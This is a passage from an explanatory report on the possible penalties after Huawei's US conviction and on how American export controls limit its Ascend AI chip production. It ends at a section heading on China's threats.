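The Associated Press figure is most likely based on the Justice Department's statement after the verdict that Huawei had lied to banks to obtain billions of dollars. If Donnelly agreed that those billions were proceeds of the fraud, she could order Huawei to forfeit them without further jury findings. There is precedent for a penalty of that size in a sanctions case. In 2014, BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion, of which about $8.83 billion was forfeiture and only $140 million was a fine.

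BNP Paribas accepted the amount, but Huawei will dispute every part of the calculation. Prosecutors would have to show how much of the banks' money Huawei got by lying, and Huawei could argue that dollar clearing gave it no proceeds to hand over.

The Constitution's ban on excessive fines is another obstacle. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to keep $357,144 that a man had failed to declare when leaving the country. The Supreme Court found this grossly disproportionate, partly because the maximum fine under the guidelines was $5,000. A $2 billion forfeiture would be 160 times Huawei's fixed maximum fines, compared with about 71 times in Bajakajian's case. But Bajakajian's money was lawful and his only crime was not reporting it, so a court would probably accept a much larger forfeiture for years of bank fraud.

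The racketeering acquittal limits what the government can seek in forfeiture. On that count, prosecutors had sought any property or contractual right that gave the defendants influence over the "Huawei Enterprise", which could have included their stakes in other Huawei companies. The forfeiture rules for the remaining counts do not allow the government to take property on that basis.

### An illustration: Skycom's $100 million

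The following calculation is an illustration, not a prediction. The indictment gives a figure of more than $100 million for Skycom's dollar transactions. The calculation uses $100 million and assumes that every payment crossed the US border and promoted the sanctions conspiracy. It also assumes that Donnelly imposes the maximum and applies the fixed limits to the other nine counts.

| | If a jury found the $100 million | If no jury found an amount |
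|---|---|---|
| Fine for money laundering conspiracy | $200 million (twice the money moved) | $500,000 |
| Fines on the other nine counts | $12 million | $12 million |
| Forfeiture of the money involved | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $312 million | $112.5 million |

Without the jury finding, Huawei's maximum fine falls by almost $200 million, but the forfeiture stays the same.

The possible fine would be smaller if prosecutors used the gain from the payments instead of their full value. For example, if Skycom made a hypothetical 10% profit on the $100 million and the court treated that $10 million as the gain, the rule on twice the gain would allow a fine of $20 million on a count.

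Huawei could also argue that the money was never its own. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a man who worked in his brother's shop did not have to forfeit profits that only the brother had received. Prosecutors would answer that Huawei controlled Skycom and so received the money indirectly. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Peters*, where the defendant had dominated the companies that received the money, but it decided that case before *Honeycutt*.

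Even on the assumptions most favorable to the government, the Skycom payments would yield at most a few hundred million dollars. To reach billions, prosecutors would have to include the banks' lending to Huawei's wider business. The technology convictions would add little, since the only income figure the indictment gives for them is $22 million from Quintel's technology.

### Restitution

Restitution compensates victims, so the amount depends on what they lost. A federal statute requires it for most fraud and property crimes. The judge sets the amount and can take up to 90 days after sentencing to do so if the victims' losses are still unclear.

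Huawei's banks may have lost very little. HSBC earned fees for its services, and there is no public evidence that Huawei failed to repay a loan. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the restitution statute does not cover the cost of a bank's own private investigation of Huawei's accounts.

The technology companies have a better claim. But some settled with Huawei years ago, and a victim cannot recover the same loss twice. Prosecutors also cannot use that $22 million as a substitute for Quintel's loss, because the Second Circuit ruled in *United States v. Zangari* (2012) that a defendant's gain is not the measure of restitution. The final amount will probably be small compared with any large forfeiture.

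### Probation for a company

After a felony conviction, a judge can put a company on probation for one to five years. The company must not commit further crimes during that time, and the judge can also order it to improve its compliance programme, report on its finances or accept an outside monitor.

A monitor could supervise Huawei's American subsidiaries fairly easily, but would find it harder to supervise the headquarters in Shenzhen. Since 2018, Chinese law has prohibited organisations in China from assisting foreign criminal proceedings without the government's approval. Huawei's staff could therefore break Chinese law if they gave a monitor internal emails without that approval.

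If a company violates its probation, the judge can sentence it again, but only within the original maximum, so the court may have little left to threaten. In 2022 a Texas judge found that the Chinese equipment maker ZTE had violated its probation through visa fraud, but let the probation end without further punishment.

### What happened to ZTE

ZTE, a smaller rival of Huawei, had been on probation after pleading guilty in 2017 to conspiring to break the Iran sanctions, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The US Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions* reports that ZTE had shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences. The company had also set up a team of about 13 people to remove evidence of the sales from its databases.

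| Part of ZTE's settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $286,992,532 |
| Criminal forfeiture | $143,496,266 |
| Settlements with the Commerce and Treasury departments | $461,871,266 |
| Total | $892,360,064 |

The Commerce Department suspended another $300 million, which ZTE would have to pay if it broke their agreement. The fine was exactly twice the forfeiture, the same ratio as in the illustration's first column. Because ZTE agreed to the amount, prosecutors did not need a jury to determine it.

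The forfeiture was more than four times the value of the American goods because the illegal shipments had earned ZTE much more than the parts were worth. ZTE had sold whole telephone networks to Iran, and its two main contracts, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, required American components.

ZTE had a strong reason to settle, because it depended on American suppliers. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining its staff and banned American companies from supplying it. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. That June it agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board in return for an end to the ban.

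The US government has less influence over Huawei than it had over ZTE, because Huawei has been under American trade restrictions since 2019 and has learned to work with fewer American parts. Civil penalties like ZTE's would also be hard to impose. The Skycom payments in the indictment ended in 2014, and the time limit for civil sanctions penalties on them had probably passed by 2019. If so, nearly all of Huawei's penalty will have to come from Donnelly's court.

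### Could the United States collect the money?

Huawei can ask Donnelly to postpone payment while it appeals. She could agree but require it to deposit money or provide a bond, which would protect the government if the company later refused to pay.

An unpaid fine gives the government a claim on all of Huawei's property, much as an unpaid tax bill does, and the claim lasts 20 years. Within the United States, officials could seize bank accounts, collect payments that American companies owe Huawei and perhaps sell its US patents. Patent royalties may be the most useful target, because Huawei sells little equipment in the country but still licenses its inventions there.

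Most of Huawei's wealth is in China, and the Chinese government is very unlikely to help collect a penalty it considers an attack on a Chinese company. Courts elsewhere do not normally enforce foreign criminal fines. Some allied governments can freeze and hand over forfeitable property under treaties with the United States, but they would have to be willing to confront Beijing.

If a foreign bank holds money subject to forfeiture, a federal statute gives the US government a more aggressive option, which is to take an equal amount from that bank's account in the United States. Using the statute against a major Chinese bank would turn a dispute about Huawei into one about the financial system, so prosecutors would probably need approval from the top of the government.

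Huawei might still choose to pay, because refusing would put its American property at risk for decades and could violate its probation. A company of its size could easily afford a total close to $100 million, but it would have much more reason to resist a forfeiture of several billion dollars.

### A deal or a pardon

Huawei and the prosecutors could negotiate before sentencing. Huawei might agree to pay a fixed sum and give up its appeal, and prosecutors might recommend a lighter sentence or drop the Seattle case. Huawei could also accept a fine above the fixed limits, as ZTE did, so the missing jury findings would no longer be an obstacle. Donnelly would not have to follow a recommended sentence.

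Prosecutors could also ask her to dismiss the charges after the verdict. The Supreme Court allowed a dismissal after conviction in *Rinaldi v. United States* (1977), when the government decided it should not have brought the case. A judge can refuse, but normally only if the request is clearly against the public interest.

President Trump could pardon Huawei without the court's permission. In March 2025, he pardoned the company that owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, two months after a judge fined it $100 million. A full pardon could cancel Huawei's unpaid fines and forfeitures, but the Supreme Court held in *Knote v. United States* (1877) that a pardon does not return money already paid into the Treasury. Huawei would therefore gain most from a pardon before it paid. Trump's term runs until January 2029, well after the sentencing date.

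There is no public sign that President Trump plans to pardon Huawei, but he has helped a Chinese company facing US penalties before. In May 2018 he said he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE "back into business", and within weeks his administration agreed to end the ban on US companies supplying ZTE.

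## What US restrictions already limit Huawei's chip business?

The US Commerce Department has restricted what Huawei can buy since May 2019, when prosecutors had accused the company of crimes but not yet proved any. Its rules now cover the software for designing Huawei's Ascend processors, the factories and memory needed to make them, and customers' use of them. These are administrative rules, which officials can adopt without a conviction. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia sells that year.

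### A blacklist based on an accusation

The Entity List names foreign parties that may receive US-controlled goods and technology only under licence. The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 foreign affiliates on 16 May 2019. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the reasons in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The bureau wrote that "Huawei has been indicted" on "13 counts of violating U.S. law", and it described in detail the sanctions counts, which concerned banking services for Iran. Prosecutors had not yet brought the trade secrets charge, so the bureau did not list stolen technology among its reasons.

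The bureau introduced the indictment with the words "to illustrate", citing it as an example of conduct that worried it, and the listing would not have lapsed if the case had collapsed. A committee of officials from several departments makes these decisions, and needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

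Anyone who wants to send Huawei an item covered by US export rules needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which presumes it will refuse. The rules cover American goods and software anywhere in the world, and foreign goods with more than a set share of American content. The bureau's 2019 notice listed 68 Huawei affiliates, including its chip design company, HiSilicon, and the bureau listed another 46 in August 2019. The notice names two of the four companies convicted in Brooklyn, Huawei Technologies and Huawei Device. It omits the other two, which are American subsidiaries, because the bureau was listing only affiliates outside the United States.

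Huawei is still on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed party, which would have covered many subsidiaries not named on the list. It suspended that change six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

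### Reaching chips made in Taiwan

The listing had a large gap at first. Huawei designed its chips in China and had them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors. These chips contained too little American material to need a licence.

Commerce closed the gap in May 2020 with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. If HiSilicon sends TSMC a design and TSMC etches the chip with a machine from the Californian company Lam Research, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip to Huawei, even though no part of the machine ends up in it.

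The May version of the rule covered chips Huawei had designed. In August 2020 Commerce extended it to chips designed by anyone else if the seller knew Huawei would buy or use them, so Huawei couldn't simply order similar chips from another company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, partly because it could no longer get the chips for its best phones and had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

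A separate 2022 rule uses the same legal idea but depends on how powerful a chip is and where it is going, not on whether Huawei is the buyer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Commerce kept that rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 when it formally abolished most of a Biden-era plan to license AI chips globally. The firm's summary of the November changes lists no repeal of the 2020 Huawei rule.

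### How the rules shaped the Ascend 950

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. It packages memory with two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Huawei sells two versions with the same dies but different memory.

Three companies dominate the market for the software used to design such chips: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, whose business is largely in the United States. The Entity List cuts Huawei off from new versions of this software and from technical support. In 2025 Commerce briefly required licences for selling it to anyone in China, then dropped the requirement, but the restrictions on Huawei stayed. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing 14-nanometre and older chips. The Ascend 950 needs much more advanced tools, so Huawei has presumably improved its own since then or kept using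 older foreign ones.

The Chinese foundry SMIC makes the dies. Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and since October 2022 it has required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The most important machines SMIC lacks are lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it sell them to China. SMIC therefore prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next generation of chips.

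Defects also explain why Huawei made the dies smaller. Its previous chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the 950 are about 400. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is roughly e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of the dies work. At that defect rate, about 18% of 665-millimetre dies would work and about 35% of 400-millimetre ones. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many working dies from each wafer, although the smaller dies give each chip less computing power.

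Huawei had got around this problem for the 910C by using TSMC's dies. Epoch AI writes that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. Commerce responded in January 2025 with a due diligence rule for foundries. They must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless an approved designer ordered it or they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

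### Memory, the tightest limit

AI chips need data delivered quickly, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted HBM exports to China, including foreign-made HBM produced with American technology.

Chinese companies anticipated the rule and had bought more than 10 million stacks by then. That stockpile has kept Ascend production going, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out in 2026. Chinese production of the stacks is only beginning, led by the memory maker CXMT, which also needs equipment under US export controls.

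The shortage shows in the design of the 950. The 950PR seems to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, similar to that in phones, and moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C. Huawei intends it for the stage in which a model reads a user's input, when calculation is the main limit. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second and suits the stage in which the model writes its answer. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

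| Chip | Probable memory source | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer legally buy. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual rises in two distributors' revenue. The chip total is more certain because *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

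### Packaging is less restricted

In the last step, a packaging company joins the dies and memory on a base with very fine wiring. China is good at packaging because foreign chip companies have sent it this work for decades. American controls are also weaker here. Of the eight steps Epoch AI lists for stacking dies, they fully cover only the one that fills the tiny vertical connections with metal. Most of the machines for aligning and bonding the dies are not on the control list, although selling an American one directly to Huawei would still require a licence.

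Huawei is trying to use this opening by stacking layers of processor circuits vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Huawei says its first stacked phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. Stacking two large AI dies is much harder because they run hotter and more of them are defective. The first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030.

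Chinese companies appear to be preparing for this. China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi does not say how much of the equipment it sells to China, if any, is for Huawei's chips.

### The warning to customers

In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules. The rules forbid anyone to buy, sell, finance or use an item if they know that its export or production broke the rules. Commerce reasoned that powerful Chinese chips, such as the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, had almost certainly been designed with American software or made with American equipment, and that nobody had obtained the necessary licence.

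The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon changed this to a warning that using them risked a violation. China protested and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the guidance. The softer wording was closer to the law, because users are liable only if they know about the violation. But the guidance made it harder for customers to claim they didn't know.

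This restriction applies to chips that score above 4,800 on a measure of performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, which gives it a score of about 8,000, so the restriction should cover it too.

The guidance is a much greater risk to a cloud provider in Malaysia or the Gulf that also buys Nvidia chips than to a Chinese company with no American business. So far, the shortage of chips may have held back Huawei's exports more than the guidance has. In September, Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) that Huawei had put off selling the chips abroad. By 1 December, Huawei Cloud was offering foreign customers an Ascend 950 computing service, according to TechNode's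 *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The guidance may still apply to customers who rent computing time, since it covers use as well as purchase.

| Rule | Introduced | Effect on Ascend | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | May 2019 | Blocks US-controlled goods and software | In force; extension to unlisted affiliates suspended |
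| Huawei foreign direct product rule | May 2020 | Blocks foreign chips made with US technology | Not among the November 2026 changes |
| Chipmaking equipment controls | October 2022 | Limit SMIC and Chinese memory makers | In force |
| HBM controls | December 2024 | Block foreign high-bandwidth memory | In force |
| Foundry due diligence rule | January 2025 | Makes it harder to order through another company | Tightened on 19 November 2026 |
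| Guidance on using Ascend | May 2025 | Exposes users, buyers and lenders to penalties | Not among the November 2026 changes |

### Huawei's output and performance in 2026

Epoch AI measures chips' computing power in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei has nearly doubled its chip production since 2025, but each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 and less than a sixth of that of the B300, one of Nvidia's main products in 2026.

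These are figures on paper, and Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice because its software is less mature. Huawei does better on memory speed, where the 950DT roughly matches the H100. It also connects more chips into one system, with 384 in a current model and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026, while Nvidia links 72 at full speed. Huawei has not published measurements of how well distant chips in its largest systems communicate.

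Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

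Huawei's chips at the site also need more electricity than Nvidia's B300 chips for the same computing power. The site's working buildings have about 170 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A rack of 72 B300 chips uses roughly 135 kilowatts, or about 0.75 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is more of a cost than a barrier.

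### A demanding customer

Huawei's best recent publicity came from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial traffic from real users. TechNode reports that over a two-hour period, the typical request began receiving an answer in 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) a second.

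Those are good speeds, but the chips had less to process than the length of the requests suggests. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) in 科技日报, a Chinese state newspaper for science and technology. That left an average of fewer than 3,000 new tokens per request. Storing earlier work is normal and takes skill, but these speeds are weak evidence of how the chips would handle 98,000 new tokens.

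Running a finished model is also easier than training a new one. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips, but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. The code DeepSeek released in December also works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company is not relying on Huawei alone.

### Have the controls worked?

One view is that the controls have kept Huawei far behind, and the best evidence is its manufacturing. In 2019 TSMC made the original Ascend 910 with a 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced in the world. Nvidia's data-centre chips did not reach that level until the following year. Seven years later, Huawei is using a Chinese process of about the same class, while Nvidia has moved on by several generations. Huawei is unlikely to have chosen smaller dies and slower memory if it could still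 order freely from TSMC and Samsung.

Epoch AI expects the gap to last. It calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, its share would rise only to about 11%. In September 2026, Huawei announced a faster schedule that aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) took that schedule into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still thought Huawei would probably be around four years behind in 2030.

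Some supporters of the controls overstate Huawei's production gap with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is plausible only if Huawei starts from almost nothing. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, which include stockpiled and smuggled memory, a 13-fold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output for that year, though growth on that scale is still very unlikely in so short a time.

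The opposing view is that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95% to 50%. Huang has an interest in selling chips in China, but Nvidia did lose sales there. The November 2026 rule may send Huawei more business, because Chinese developers who had been renting Nvidia chips abroad will have to find alternatives. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s.

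More customers could make Huawei's chips better as well as more profitable. Nvidia's greatest advantage is arguably its software, CUDA, which it has improved for years with help from the world's leading AI developers. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find faults in its equivalent software and help to fix them. Epoch AI accepts this argument, but thinks the process has barely begun and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. Chu (2026) made a similar case in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, published in the state-owned *Global Times*, presenting DeepSeek's release as a way for other developers to avoid years of costly adaptation. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts openly available AI models, goes further in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, suggesting that AI development could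 come to centre on China.

Both the American controls and Chinese policy protect Huawei from foreign competition. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that US rules permitted, and Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before the Commerce Department listed Huawei. Huawei's Ascend chips also predate the listing. Without the American controls, Huawei would probably still have become a competitor, though perhaps with fewer Chinese customers and better chips.

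The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how many good chips Huawei can make and the other is about who wants them. For now, Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet existing demand, so extra customers would help it little in the short run. The evidence up to 2026 therefore favours supporters of the controls. Opponents have a stronger case about the 2030s, when China should be making much more of its own memory and Huawei's software will have had years of heavy use. An earlier test will come in 2027, the first year Huawei has to manage without its foreign stockpile.

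## What does the conviction add to US pressure on Huawei's chips?

The conviction allows the US Commerce Department to take away Huawei's export privileges for up to ten years. Such an order would probably do little to slow Ascend production, since the department already blocks most of what Huawei would want from the United States. The verdict may matter more politically, because it makes relaxing the existing restrictions harder to justify.

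### A ban of up to ten years

Under section 4819(e) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of commerce may bar a convicted party from exporting any item from the United States, sending it on from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country. The ban can cover goods that normally need no licence. The secretary can also revoke any export licence in which the party has an interest.

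Qualifying convictions include violations of export controls and of regulations issued under IEEPA, several espionage offences, and conspiracies under 18 U.S.C. § 371. Three of Huawei's ten convictions qualify: the two sanctions counts and the conspiracy to deceive the sanctions agency. Bank fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets do not qualify, although the trade secrets conviction is the one most closely connected with technology.

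The jury convicted only Huawei Technologies on the three qualifying counts. The Commerce Department could extend an order to companies connected with Huawei Technologies through ownership, control or trade, such as its chip designer, HiSilicon. But the department would first have to show the connection and give those companies notice and the chance of a formal hearing.

### Compared with the Entity List

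Under the Entity List, Huawei's suppliers need licences to sell to it. Section 4819(e) restricts exports by the convicted company, but in practice Commerce's standard denial order also forbids others to send the company American items or repair those it already has.

Suppose Huawei wants to send an American-made testing instrument that it bought before 2019 to an independent customer in Malaysia. If the instrument needs no licence for Malaysia, the Entity List does not stop the shipment, because Huawei is the sender and not the recipient. A standard denial order would stop it, and would also forbid a Malaysian engineer from repairing the instrument while Huawei still owned it.

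| | Entity List | Denial order after a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reasonable cause to believe that a party threatens US security or foreign policy | A conviction under one of the listed laws |
| Supplying Huawei | Needs a licence, which Commerce presumes it will refuse | Standard order forbids it |
| Exports by Huawei itself | Not restricted by the listing alone | Standard order forbids those involving American items |
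| Repairing American goods Huawei owns | Not restricted by the listing alone | Standard order forbids it |
| Other Huawei companies | Covers those named on the list | Can cover related companies after notice and the chance of a hearing |
| Length | No end date | Up to ten years from the conviction |

Licences were once an important exception to the Entity List. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021), a report for Congress, says Microsoft reportedly received one to sell Huawei mass-market software. Commerce officials also reportedly told chip companies that they could get licences for products that did not support 5G mobile networks. But in 2024 Commerce revoked several licences, including those that let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei processors for laptops and phones. A denial order could end any remaining licences, but Commerce has left few in place.

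The order would matter even less for Ascend. SMIC makes the chips, and an order against Huawei would not stop SMIC from buying equipment for its own factories, though other rules already restrict those purchases. The standard order mainly covers items exported from the United States, so it would not clearly apply to a processor made in China. It could cause more trouble for Huawei's foreign cloud and telecoms businesses if they need to move equipment with American parts between countries.

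As of early December 2026, less than two weeks after the verdict, Commerce does not appear to have announced a denial order or any other step based on it. This is not surprising, because the department has usually issued such orders after sentencing, which is due in September 2027. The Justice Department officials quoted by The Jerusalem Post on the verdict did not call for tighter chip controls.

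The US government could take a much stronger measure against Huawei without a conviction. IEEPA allows the president to freeze foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency, as Mulligan and Linebaugh explain. If the Treasury fully froze Huawei's assets, banks would have to stop handling its dollar payments, and foreign companies that kept dealing with it could face sanctions themselves. No president has done this in the eight years since prosecutors filed the case, so the lack of a guilty verdict was probably not the main reason Washington held back.

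### Getting off the list

Congress made it harder to remove Huawei from the Entity List in a defence law it passed in December 2019. According to Mulligan and Linebaugh, the law requires the secretary of commerce to certify four things first:

- Huawei has resolved the charges that led to its listing.
- It has resolved any other charges that it violated US sanctions.
- Regulations sufficiently restrict trade in items that would threaten the security of American telecoms systems.
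- Commerce has reduced the other security threats from Huawei as far as possible.

The first two conditions require the charges to be resolved, but they don't require Huawei to be innocent. An acquittal on the sanctions counts would have met much of the first condition. The conviction leaves the charges open for now, because Huawei plans to appeal, but could eventually resolve them too. If Huawei lost its appeal and paid its penalty, or reached a settlement, a secretary could argue that no charges remained. The separate Seattle case would not prevent Huawei from meeting the second condition, because it concerns T-Mobile's robot rather than sanctions.

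The last two conditions would be harder to meet, and the verdict has little to do with them. The jury did not consider whether Huawei's equipment was safe.

The law may also constrain the president less than it appears to. The law firm Orrick's *New Syria North Korea and Other Sanctions Provisions Enacted* (2019) said that it "purports to restrict" the administration's discretion, which leaves room for doubt about whether Congress can bind the president in this way. The conditions also apply only to removing Huawei from the list. Commerce can license Huawei's suppliers without meeting them, and only has to send Congress an annual report on those licences. A president who wanted to help Huawei could therefore leave it on the list and approve more sales.

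The conviction makes either course more embarrassing. In 2019 the Commerce Department could cite only an indictment, but it can now cite a jury's finding that Huawei broke the Iran sanctions.

### Banks, suppliers and allies

There is little sign so far that banks have changed their dealings with Huawei because of the verdict, although a conviction for defrauding banks should worry them more than anyone. A guilty verdict is much stronger evidence than the press reports that could trigger an extra review at BNP Paribas. But the most cautious banks had years to leave before the verdict, and HSBC ended its relationship with Huawei in 2017.

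Even if more foreign banks stopped serving Huawei, the effect on chip production would probably be small. Huawei can pay SMIC and other Chinese suppliers in yuan through Chinese banks, without dollar clearing. Foreign banks would matter more if Huawei began selling large numbers of Ascend chips abroad, but it cannot yet meet demand in China.

The verdict did not change what suppliers may legally sell to Huawei, and those that obey US rules had already stopped selling it most advanced technology. Companies willing to smuggle memory chips to Huawei are unlikely to stop because of the conviction. Any damage to Huawei is hard to measure from financial markets because it has no publicly traded shares.

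Some allied governments had also made their decisions about Huawei long before the trial. Sisak and Neumeister noted that Canada and Britain had already blacklisted the company and that the verdict's effect on its worldwide business was unclear. Britain's experience suggests that chip restrictions influence allies more than criminal charges do. In January 2020, a year after prosecutors brought the Iran charges, Britain still allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July because the new US chip rule made it doubtful that Huawei could keep supplying equipment that British experts could trust.

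The verdict may have more influence on governments that are still deciding whether to restrict Huawei. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks in the European Union, and supporters can now cite the convictions. But removing Huawei's antennas from those networks would not directly affect how many AI chips the company can make in China.

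### Congress was worried about Nvidia

Congress was already discussing tighter chip controls in November 2026, but because of Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. She had led a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Frank reported that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which it did on 23 November, the day before the Huawei verdict.

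John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for "bipartisan export control legislation in the year-end national defense bill" in the committee's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Tang reported that one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

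All of this began before the verdict, and these proposals concern China's access to American chips, not Huawei's ability to make its own. Like the November rule on renting chips abroad, they could bring Huawei more customers. The verdict gives supporters of the bills another example of a Chinese company evading US rules, but it does not seem to have led to a new proposal.

### The summit in Shenzhen

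Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Huawei's home city of Shenzhen on 19 November, while the jury was deliberating in Brooklyn. The meeting, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, was their third of the year and lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump called Xi "my friend", while Xi said the two countries should manage their differences.

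The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips and produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). In the main announcement about AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

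AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. He described Trump's position as a "very firm line". He said China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry, and that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, Beijing may have been bargaining more for the tools, memory and components that Chinese chipmakers still need from abroad than for more Nvidia chips.

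None of these accounts reports that Trump and Xi discussed the Huawei case. They could have raised it privately, but they did not yet know the verdict.

### What China threatened

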